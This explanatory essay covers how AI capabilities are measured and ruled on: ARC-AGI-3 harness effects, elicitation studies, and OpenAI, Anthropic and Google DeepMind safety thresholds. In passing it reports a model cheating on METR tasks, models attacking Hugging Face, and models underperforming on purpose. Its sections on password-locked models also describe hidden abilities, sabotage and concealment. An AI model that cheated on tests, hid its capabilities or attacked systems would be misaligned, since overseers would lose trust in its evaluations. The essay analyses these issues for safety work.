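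A forecaster might give an 80% chance that agreement comes this century and think that, if it does, it is equally likely to come before or after 2050. That forecaster is giving only a 40% chance of agreement by 2050.

This question measures expert opinion, so panellists can use evidence that nobody anticipated when writing the question, and the result doesn't depend on anyone reviving a chatbot contest. But the answer can be misleading if the panel is slow to change its mind or overreacts to a launch. It also depends on who is on the panel. If 49% of members think AGI exists, replacing a few of them could change the result without any change in AI.

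Marcus and Brundage's bet relies on both tasks and judges. The judges, whom both men have to accept, may count a task that no system has done if a system could have done it with roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. Metaculus could have used a rule like this for its Atari game. But the judges may have to rule on something that never happened, and two honest experts could easily disagree about whether ten weeks would have been enough.

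Judging a forecast can be difficult even for someone with only her own record at stake. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores ten predictions that a forecaster made that January. One was that AI wouldn't be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal. After a run of AI proofs, she decided that this prediction had clearly failed, but when she came to score it she found the matter "a bit more ambiguous than I assumed".

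The panel's forecast of 2050 is 18 years later than the 2032 forecast for Metaculus's stronger question, partly because the panel's milestone, outdoing top professionals in every desk job, is harder than passing Metaculus's four tests. But Sarma and colleagues find that people with the same definition and the same data still predict very different dates. They also say that the field has too few resolved forecasts to check anyone's record, and questions that stay open because nobody runs the test worsen the shortage.

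## Can a model have a capability that its tests miss?

A model can fail a test and still have the ability being tested. The tester may have phrased the task badly, withheld a useful tool or stopped the model too soon. Sometimes nobody runs the required tests at all, which may keep Metaculus's weaker AGI question open for years.

Good elicitation, the work of getting a model's best performance, helps testers avoid missing a capability. It can be as simple as asking the model to write out its reasoning or as involved as training it further. A sound pass shows that the model has the ability, but because no tester can try every prompt, tool and training method, a failure shows only that the testers didn't find it with the methods they tried.

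How much a failure means depends on how good the attempt was. Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that a model can or can't break into a certain kind of server. If it can, her test has a 60% chance of bringing the ability out. If it can't, there is a 1% chance that it passes by a fluke. After a pass, she should be about 98% confident that the model has the ability. After a failure, the probability that it has the ability is

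(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 0.29

If elicitation brings out an ability 95% of the time, a model that has the ability would fail the test only 5% of the time, so a failure is good evidence that the model lacks it. Running a weaker test ten times wouldn't provide equally good evidence if every run fails for the same reason, such as a missing tool.

### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a model

ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's set of games without instructions, is a good case to study because people have run the same models on it in several different ways. Under the rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the score for a level is

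level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

Here "human actions" is the median human baseline. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for any length of time without lowering its score. Squaring the ratio increases the penalty for trial and error, so a model that takes ten times as many actions as the baseline scores 1%. A model that takes fewer actions than the baseline can score slightly more than 100% on a level, but not on a whole game.

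Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the levels are worth 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15 of the game's score, and the benchmark score is the average over all the games. A model that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%, on that game. If it needs twice as many actions as the baseline on each of those three levels, it gets a quarter of the credit and scores 10%.

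A total of 10% therefore doesn't mean that the model won one game in ten. Alberto made this mistake in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* when he wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8%, solved "fewer than 1 in 10 games" that people could beat. He also said that humans reliably score above 90%, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

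The human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 has changed since the benchmark launched in March 2026. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the baseline was originally the second-best result among ten first-time players. The April revision replaced this with the median, which is easier to match, so a model's score could rise even if it played the same way.

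ARC Prize also stops a model when it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the effect on scores negligible, because a model that slow would earn less than 4% for the level anyway. But the levels come in order, so stopping a model on level two keeps it from trying levels three to five, which carry 80% of the points. A model that learns a game's rules slowly and then plays well would look much like one that never learns them.

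### What two settings did for GPT-5.6 Sol

Sol's score of 7.8% puzzled OpenAI, because the model had helped solve open problems in mathematics and had beaten the game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's staff looked at the attempts and found two features of ARC Prize's harness that made it hard for Sol to learn.

The harness deleted Sol's private reasoning after every action. Sol still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work the game out again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so in a long game Sol could lose the record of its early experiments too.

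OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One retains the private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting off the beginning. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. Sol also completed all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

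OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet accepted the settings as fair. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he objects to harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark", but not to general settings that any customer can use, provided that testers report the settings and the cost.

The headline's comparison with Claude Opus 5 is less sound. Sol's 38.3% comes from the public games, whereas Opus 5's 30.2% comes from the official leaderboard, which never uses them, so the two scores don't show which model is better at the games. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) also reports testing the model only at the High reasoning setting because the testing window was short. Opus 5 might have done better at a higher setting.

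### Opposite verdicts on GPT-6 Astra

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets it keep any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features designed by the model's developer, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction.

The table gives ARC Prize's results on its semi-private games, which it shows only to the models it tests. "Reasoning effort" is a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts. The 50% bar is an example and doesn't come from any policy.

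| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Does Astra reach 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | Only on Provider Adapter |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | Only on Provider Adapter |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | Only on Provider Adapter |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | On both |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | On both |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | On both |

At low effort, Astra scores far below 50% on one harness and well above it on the other. If a law required safeguards for any model that scored at least 50%, two honest testers could run Astra at the same effort and disagree about whether the law applied.

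On the Standard harness, Astra did worse with a little private reasoning than with none, possibly because a model without private reasoning has to think in its reply, which the harness keeps. Some of the gap could also be chance, because ARC Prize relies on a single run.

ARC Prize reports both scores because they measure different things. The Standard harness shows how models from different companies compare under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter harness shows how well a model does with the tools its developer built for it, which is closer to what a paying customer gets.

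According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had also published, set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, even though the two scores came from different harnesses. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, still about eight times as high. Readers who saw only the widely repeated comparison would have credited the new model with an improvement that came partly from the harness software.

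ARC Prize also tried a harness called PRO-LONG, which let Astra write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols. ARC Prize treats the result as the joint performance of the model and its tools, since the human testers couldn't run code.

Chollet's distinction between general settings and custom-made harnesses suits a benchmark of how well a model handles unfamiliar tasks, but it would be a bad rule for a safety threshold. A criminal who wants to attack a power company can spend months building software for that one purpose, so a safety tester needs to try custom-made harnesses too.

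The choice of harness no longer determines whether the strongest models can play these games. By 22 November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. It also listed Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.8%, and the harness might still matter a great deal for a model like that.

### What makes a pass sound

A pass can also mislead. To show this, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves that people made. Any model could pass with enough outside help, so a pass is evidence of an ability only if the ability came from the model. The same problem arises when a model cheats, as Sol did on some of METR's tasks.

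This matters for a claim about Opus 5 from Strands Agents, which makes a harness. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* compares the company's score of 99.95% with the model's official 30.16% and credits the difference to the harness. It doesn't name the set of games, but it mentions 25 games, which is the size of the public set, while the semi-private set has 55. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* also treats outside results on ARC-AGI-3 as self-reported scores on public games.

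If Strands Agents did use the public set, its comparison changes the games as well as the harness. *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's paper, describes the private games as significantly harder than the public ones, but the organization's testing policy describes the public ones as harder. With the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which fits the paper's description better. The public games had also been online for about four months when Opus 5 came out, so they could have been in its training data.

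Strands Agents describes its harness as the same minimal one developers use every day, but the version it tested draws on the PRO-LONG research, which also used ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 still did much of the work of solving the games, writing 734 scripts across the 25 games. The result is decent evidence that Opus 5 can solve these games when it can run code, but weak evidence of how it would do on games that nobody had seen.

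An experiment with the older Opus 4.6 shows that it can be hard to tell whether a score reflects the model's ability or that of the people who built its harness. On one game, the model scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness from researchers at Duke University. On another, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The 97.1% score shows that Opus 4.6 could read the screen and make sensible moves, so its original 0% on that game was misleading. But the researchers had supplied part of the strategy, and it didn't help on the other game.

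A model can also score well with help from another model. In *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, Bedi (2026) reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.4% after learning from manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. This shows that Gemini can follow a good manual, but the benchmark is supposed to test whether a model can succeed without one.

### Recognising an ability after release

Bedi's work for Agno, a company that makes software for AI agents, also shows how long it can take people to recognise what a model can do. GPT-5.6 Sol came out on 9 July 2026. All the scores below are for Sol on the 25 public games.

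| Reported by | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 29 July | Official harness | 13.3% |
| OpenAI, 29 July | Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Agno, 25 August | Agno's harness, "cold" run | 96.15% |
| Agno, 25 August | Agno's harness, best "warm" run | 100% |

Agno's labels suggest that the cold run began without lessons from earlier attempts, which makes it the fairer comparison. Its score should still count for less than OpenAI's 38.3% as evidence of performance on unfamiliar games, because people who build a harness around public games can learn from those games.

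Suppose a policy had set a threshold of 50% on these games. On OpenAI's figures, Sol had not reached it by the end of July, but in late August the model was shown to be capable of almost twice that score. If OpenAI hadn't changed the model in the meantime, Sol had been capable of passing the threshold since its release, and people had used it for almost seven weeks while everyone thought it was below the threshold. An accurate verdict in July would have been that nobody had yet got the model to 50%.

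The same thing had happened on a larger scale with chain of thought, the practice of having a model write out intermediate steps. Researchers found in 2022 that this improves the reasoning of existing language models. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, it began as outside software wrapped around GPT-3, and OpenAI later built the idea into its o1 model. Earlier tests of GPT-3 had accurately measured how well it answered straight away, but people had taken them as evidence of how well it could reason.

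### How much can elicitation add?

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues surveyed techniques for improving a finished model, such as better prompts, access to tools, and generating several answers and picking the best. To compare gains on different tasks, they estimated how much more computing the original training would have needed to produce the same improvement. Most of the techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training computing, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of a task, typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

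These estimates come from published results on older models, not from new experiments. They also don't measure what the techniques missed. To do that, researchers need a model they know has a hidden ability.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues built such models for *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained language models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Then they tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often recovered all of it, and could also unlock abilities hidden behind other passwords.

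A few demonstrations could hardly teach a difficult skill from nothing, so this suggests that fine-tuning reveals what a model can already do. But the method can't be used in the case that matters most, when a model can do something better than any person, because nobody can write the demonstrations. The researchers found that rewarding the model for good answers often worked instead, but less reliably.

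*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) made the abilities harder to find by training models so that their internal processing is disrupted when the password is missing. Good prompts still recovered the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered it on a programming task. A tester who used only prompts could therefore have found the model's hidden knowledge but missed its ability to program.

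In all these experiments, researchers hid the ability themselves, so they knew when they had found it. Testers of an ordinary model don't know in advance what it can do, so they can't tell whether they have found everything. A model may also underperform on purpose.

The 2026 ARC-AGI-3 results cover much newer models. Switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter harness raised Astra's score by 36 percentage points at maximum effort and by about 80 points at low effort. The elicitation gain therefore varied with effort even on one benchmark, and a tester who measured it only at maximum effort would have badly underestimated it at low effort.

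### Setting a safety margin

If later elicitation could raise a model's score, testers can allow for this by acting before the score reaches the threshold. The gap between the score at which they act and the threshold itself is a safety margin. When they expect gains to multiply the score, the calculation is

score at which to act = threshold / expected gain

Suppose the threshold is 50% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, and an evaluator expects later elicitation to help as much as OpenAI's two settings helped Sol. Those settings multiplied Sol's score by about 2.9, so she would add safeguards to any model that scored at least 17%. Sol scored 13.3% on the official harness, so she would not have added safeguards, and it would have gone on to score 96% without them. She would have added them only if she had expected at least a 3.8-fold gain.

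A similar calculation works with training compute. Suppose tests using today's methods would first detect a dangerous ability in a model trained with 100 units of compute. If better elicitation improves a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute, a 20-unit model might have the ability, so precautions should start there. If the improvement is equivalent to a twentyfold increase, they should start at 5 units. Both multiples are in the range that Davidson and colleagues found, and a developer with a 10-unit model would need safeguards only under the twentyfold margin.

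There is no obvious way to choose the size of the margin. Gains vary from task to task, and combining several techniques may add much more than using one, or hardly more if they all fix the same problem. The right margin also depends on how hard the testers have already tried, because a team that has fine-tuned a model and built custom software for it has less left to discover than one that used a few prompts.

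The margin also has to cover techniques developed after the test. If a company retests its model every three months and can withdraw it, the margin has to cover three months of new techniques. If the company releases the model for anyone to download, people can go on improving its performance for years, and the company can't take it back.

A margin large enough to cover every capability that might later be discovered would put safeguards on nearly every model, including many that will never be dangerous. Those safeguards have drawbacks, such as blocking legitimate requests from security researchers. The right margin therefore depends on how likely a model is to cross the threshold undetected and how much harm that could do.

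## How have AI companies ruled on their own safety thresholds?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind set their own safety thresholds, test their own models against them and announce the results. Several times since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have said they couldn't tell whether a model had reached a threshold and would apply the safeguards anyway, which is called precautionary activation.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff first run automated tests with pass marks chosen in advance. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, weighs the results with any other evidence and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's top management can accept or reject. The thresholds concern severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the High threshold if it makes an existing way of causing such harm significantly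 more dangerous, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before releasing it. It reaches the Critical threshold if it creates a new way of causing such harm, and OpenAI then needs safeguards even during development.

### High in biology, without proof

OpenAI defines a model as High in biology if it gives "novices", people with a basic technical background, meaningfully more help in making a known biological or chemical threat than the tools they could have used in 2021. In July 2025, it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks, as High. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

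The test results were mixed. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio gave the agent ten very hard questions that required finding obscure publications. It answered four, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. On 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, the agent did no better than earlier models. Seven outside experts tried a version that didn't refuse dangerous requests. They found that it might compress days of research into minutes, but that its mistakes could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

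OpenAI mainly argued that its previous models had already been close to High, and that several small improvements can add up to crossing the threshold. This is a good argument, because if each model is 2% better than the last, a company that compares each model only with the one before will never see a dramatic change, even if the tenth model can do something the first couldn't. An OpenAI employee quoted by Fortune (2025) said that releasing the agent without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", even though nobody could be sure it was dangerous.

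A month later, OpenAI used almost the same words about GPT-5, and in February 2026 it was still treating new models as High in biology. Once the safeguards are running, the company has less reason to pay for research into whether they are necessary. A High rating in biology is therefore better evidence of a model's safeguards than of its capabilities.

### Three tests for High in cybersecurity

A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks. It could do this by automating either whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations.

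By late 2025, OpenAI expected to reach this threshold soon. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% in August on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a hacker breaks into a system to find a hidden string of text. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI's post about its preparations also described High differently from its framework, including models that "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. Assisting with an attack is a lower bar than automating one, so a model could meet the post's description of High without meeting the framework's.

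On 5 February 2026, OpenAI gave its first High rating in cybersecurity to GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. For this rating, the company went back to the framework's wording. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) identifies three skills that every severe attack OpenAI studied required, and pairs each skill with a test.

| Test | Skill | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional capture-the-flag | Finding and exploiting flaws | Level with its successor | Level with its predecessor |
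| CVE-Bench | Attacking websites consistently | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range | Whole attacks on a simulated network | 8 of 15 scenarios | 12 of 15 scenarios |

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests. OpenAI had decided that GPT-5.2-Codex wasn't consistent enough, but the two models' scores on CVE-Bench, the consistency test, are only three percentage points apart. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so that gap is about three attempts out of 102.

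The improvement on Cyber Range is more convincing. The new model worked out that a server was running altered software, found a copy, reverse-engineered it and used what it learned to break in. Earlier models had managed this only when testers gave them the memory addresses they needed. But a model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 tries, which makes passing much easier, as did the ten attempts per prompt in Alexander's picture bet. A model that succeeds on one try in ten would pass about 81% of the time. Cyber Range therefore shows which attacks a model can sometimes carry out, but an attacker who gets only one chance would need a more reliable model.

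GPT-5.3-Codex did less well in tests by Irregular, an outside security company. It did not beat the older GPT-5.2 Thinking in any of Irregular's three categories of challenge, and it solved nothing on a harder test of multi-stage attacks. Irregular had run the older model with a different harness, so the comparison is rough.

OpenAI considers success on all three of its tests "necessary but not sufficient" for High, because none of them involves a well-defended network that people are monitoring. Passing them all therefore does not confirm that a model has reached High. OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out High and activated the safeguards.

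Altman was less careful in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), where he called GPT-5.3-Codex the first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity". Someone who read only his post would think OpenAI had confirmed that the model reached the threshold.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Within a week of the release, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53. The law took effect in January 2026 and requires large AI companies to publish a safety framework and follow it. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports both sides.

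The complaint is about misalignment safeguards, which protect against a model that itself acts harmfully, for example by sabotaging research or hiding what it can do. OpenAI's framework requires these safeguards for a model with High cybersecurity capability if the company uses it internally on a large scale. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have them.

OpenAI replied that it needs these safeguards only when a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It conceded that its framework's wording was "ambiguous", and said it had explained the intended meaning in the system card. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, responded, "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

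The framework's entry for High in cybersecurity mentions long-range autonomy only in its description of the risk, not as a condition in the adjacent list of required safeguards. A separate table lists long-range autonomy as a research topic. Its "potential response" is to require a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High or Critical in any tracked category, which either side could cite. OpenAI's reading fits the purpose of the safeguards, but Calvin's is closer to the wording of the cybersecurity requirements.

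OpenAI's position is less well supported by the evidence. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated long-range autonomy, but also that it had no robust way to test for it and had relied on substitutes. OpenAI assumed that the model fell short on autonomy, even though it had assumed that the model was High in cybersecurity when it couldn't tell whether it was. US government testers saw the model make new findings after tens of hours of work, which is some evidence of long-range autonomy.

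OpenAI also acknowledged that it monitored internal use after the fact, and that this monitoring would not have been adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal deployment. If the stricter reading of the framework is correct, the company appears not to have complied with it.

OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had followed the law. A violation could cost the company millions of dollars. California's Attorney General would not say whether there was an investigation.

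### Astra's path to Critical

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a broad goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model then still in development. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra the company's first Critical model.

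Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during that test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, Astra also built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a hardened operating system.

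This is much stronger evidence than OpenAI had for GPT-5.3-Codex, because Astra did the kind of thing the threshold describes. The match still isn't perfect, because the published examples involve browsers and one operating system, which may not be "many" critical systems, and the announcement doesn't make clear how much the experts guided the model. A company that wanted to avoid the ruling could have used either point. OpenAI also kept the threshold's April 2025 wording instead of making it harder to meet when a model came close.

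It is less clear that OpenAI followed its own rule about what happens next. The 2025 framework required it to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The framework didn't contain such a standard, and OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. Some training and testing of Astra continued under the new controls. On 18 August, eleven days after the first announcement, OpenAI was still describing the update to its framework as future work. It had expected to work out the missing safeguards before a model came close to the threshold. If the controls it introduced in August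 were those safeguards, as it could argue, it worked them out afterwards.

The threshold was not the only reason for the pause, because OpenAI was also reacting to its models' attack on Hugging Face. The threshold had a clearer effect on 7 August, when OpenAI began to require monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools. The company estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, so doubt about whether the threshold had been reached was enough to make OpenAI accept this expense.

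### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds critical capability levels. At these levels, a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company also sets an alert threshold below each level, and its early-warning tests are meant to detect a model as it approaches that level. This safety margin is necessary because later improvements in elicitation can reveal capabilities that earlier tests missed.

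In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the alert for the first cybersecurity level. Google ruled that the model had not reached that level, but planned to test more often and speed up its work on safeguards.

OpenAI might have treated a similar result as High. Google separates its warning from its judgment that a model has reached the capability level, so readers can tell whether the company thinks the model has reached it. However, an alert leads to preparation and doesn't automatically trigger the safeguards for that level. If the tests have missed something, a model above the level could be in use while the company is still preparing.

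### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, originally used AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Each level was a set of safeguards, and models that passed certain capability thresholds needed a stricter set. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

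In May 2025, Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 without being sure that the model needed them. These safeguards are mainly meant to stop people with modest resources and expertise from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. In its account of the third version of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that biology had turned out to be a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

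OpenAI reached the same conclusion about ChatGPT agent two months after Anthropic's decision. Their agreement is weak evidence that either model was dangerous, because each company reported only that it could no longer show its model was safe.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, released on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations alone, but it has promised to stay in line with them when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Its new safety roadmaps contain public goals that are "not hard commitments".

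The main reason it gives is that a pause by one company might make the world less safe, because careless developers would carry on and set the pace. It adds that ambiguous test results make it hard to persuade others of the danger, that governments have been slow to act, and that a single company may be unable to provide the strictest safeguards. For example, RAND has judged the security needed against the most capable state hackers to be "currently not possible".

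These reasons to doubt that pausing alone would work may be sound, but none of them shows that the dangers are smaller than Anthropic thought in 2023, when it already had competitors. Since then, the next levels had come closer and begun to look much more burdensome. Anthropic says fairly openly that the burden of ASL-3 was reasonable and that the burden of higher levels might not be. It also says that it could have defined ASL-4 so that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's intended spirit. Announcing the change was more honest than adopting an easy definition would have been, but Anthropic still removed the promise before it reached the levels where keeping it was likely to hurt the company.

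### From replacing a junior researcher to doubling progress

Anthropic has also changed how it judges whether AI is speeding up AI research. Under the old policy, one threshold was whether a model could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher. For Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied partly on surveys of its own staff. Each survey had fewer than twenty participants, and Anthropic reported that none of them thought the model could do the job.

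Employees who use a model all day know things about it that benchmarks can't measure. But they are judging their employer's product, and their answer to whether it could replace a junior colleague depends on what they think junior colleagues do.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, gives two ways to reach the current threshold. One is that models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which the policy defines as a doubling of the rate of progress that is plausibly due in large part to automated research.

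The first is much harder to reach than the old threshold. A model could replace every junior researcher at the company and still fall short if the senior ones were needed. According to the policy itself, it may make sense to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' worth of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, better methods and more computing normally make training nine times as effective each year. At double the rate, the yearly gain would be

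9² = 81

This differs from researchers' productivity, which could double without doubling progress if the work also depends on scarce computing power. So even if every employee in a survey reported getting twice as much done, that wouldn't show that the threshold had been crossed.

The definition helps with the dispute over Cotra's conclusion that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed this threshold. Under the July wording, a doubling like the one METR estimated counts as dramatic. But the policy refers to AI's "aggregate capabilities", while METR's estimate was for well-specified tasks, which are probably the easiest to speed up. The doubling also has to be relative to the fastest progress Anthropic saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research.

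The uncertainty in METR's figure matters even more. METR's researchers wouldn't have been surprised by a speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times, which in Anthropic's example would mean yearly gains of about 17 times (9^1.3) or 729 times (9³). Cotra's conclusion is reasonable as a best guess, but an estimate right on the threshold with such a wide range can't show that Anthropic has passed it.

OpenAI would need a much larger speed-up than Anthropic before it applied its top rating for AI self-improvement, Critical. One definition of Critical requires producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. If AI research at both companies sped up from the same starting point to twice its earlier rate, Anthropic would have reached its threshold and OpenAI would be less than halfway to its own.

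Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, have also become more specific. CB-1 covers help for people with basic technical backgrounds, and Anthropic plans to keep its ASL-3 protections in place for it, so the doubt of 2025 no longer affects what the company does. CB-2 covers new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a team with millions of dollars could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists in the world with the necessary skills. This definition leaves less room to argue about what the threshold means, but nobody can safely test a model against it directly by letting such a team try.

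### Were the rules clarified, replaced or relaxed?

Companies usually present a rewritten rule as an improvement, so it helps to compare the change with their stated reason and with the models they were about to release.

| Change | Timing | Reason given | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI removes its "low" and "medium" levels | April 2025, three months before its first High rating | They played no part in its decisions | Clarified |
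| OpenAI takes persuasion out of its framework | April 2025 | It doesn't fit the definition of severe harm | Relaxed, though other OpenAI policies still cover it |
| OpenAI ties misalignment safeguards to autonomy | February 2026, in the system card for the model concerned | The old wording was ambiguous | Relaxed, compared with the written list |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause | February 2026, with models close to some thresholds | Pausing alone could make the world less safe | Relaxed |
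| Anthropic adopts a new AI research threshold | 2026, soon after the surveys on Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Part of a wider move away from ASLs | Replaced, with a bar that is harder to reach |

OpenAI described its April 2025 changes to the levels as "clarified capability levels", which is fair for the first row. But the same revision also moved long-range autonomy from the list of tracked risks to a list of research topics, because OpenAI thought it didn't yet understand the threat well enough. Ten months later, the company argued that GPT-5.3-Codex didn't need misalignment safeguards because it lacked long-range autonomy, but OpenAI had no threshold that anyone could use to check this claim.

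OpenAI's framework also lets the company relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections, but only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. The rule responds to the same worry about careless rivals that Anthropic gave as a reason for dropping its promise. Anthropic had also warned in earlier policies that it might revise key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones.

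## What does doubt about a crossing do to threat models and commitments?

Most of the threat models behind companies' safety thresholds take the form "if AI systems can do X under conditions Y, harm Z becomes possible." Doubt about whether a system can do X doesn't make the conditional less true, just as "if the dam breaks, the village floods" holds even when nobody knows what state the dam is in. A problem arises when X is so vague that nobody could determine whether a system can do it.

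### Threat models with a vague first half

Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) gives a detailed example. X is the ability to advise someone on making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon well enough to give them a substantial chance of success. Karnofsky suggests this could mean a chance above 10% for someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The conditions Y are that the person can get the model's help, by getting round its refusals or stealing a copy, and can obtain the materials. Z is a catastrophe that previously only a few experts could have caused.

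If X is replaced with a vaguer term, the claim becomes "Once AGI arrives, amateurs will be able to build biological weapons." Nobody can test this version, because testers wouldn't know which experiment to run, even approximately. For Karnofsky's version, they can at least describe the ideal experiment, in which one group of novices gets the model, another gets only search engines and textbooks, and the testers count how many in each group produce the weapon. They can't run that experiment, but they can approximate it with a harmless pathogen that poses similar difficulties. They can also have a human expert play the part of a future AI over Slack to learn where novices get stuck.

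People can also accept the vague version but deny that it applies. A developer could agree that AGI would be dangerous, then argue that its model isn't AGI because it forgets last week's conversation. That memory gap would not reassure anyone worried about the model giving weapons advice. Aguilera Briones argues that nobody can decide whether a regulatory trigger tied to AGI has been met until the term is defined, but that research on what systems do and what risks they pose can go ahead without the label.

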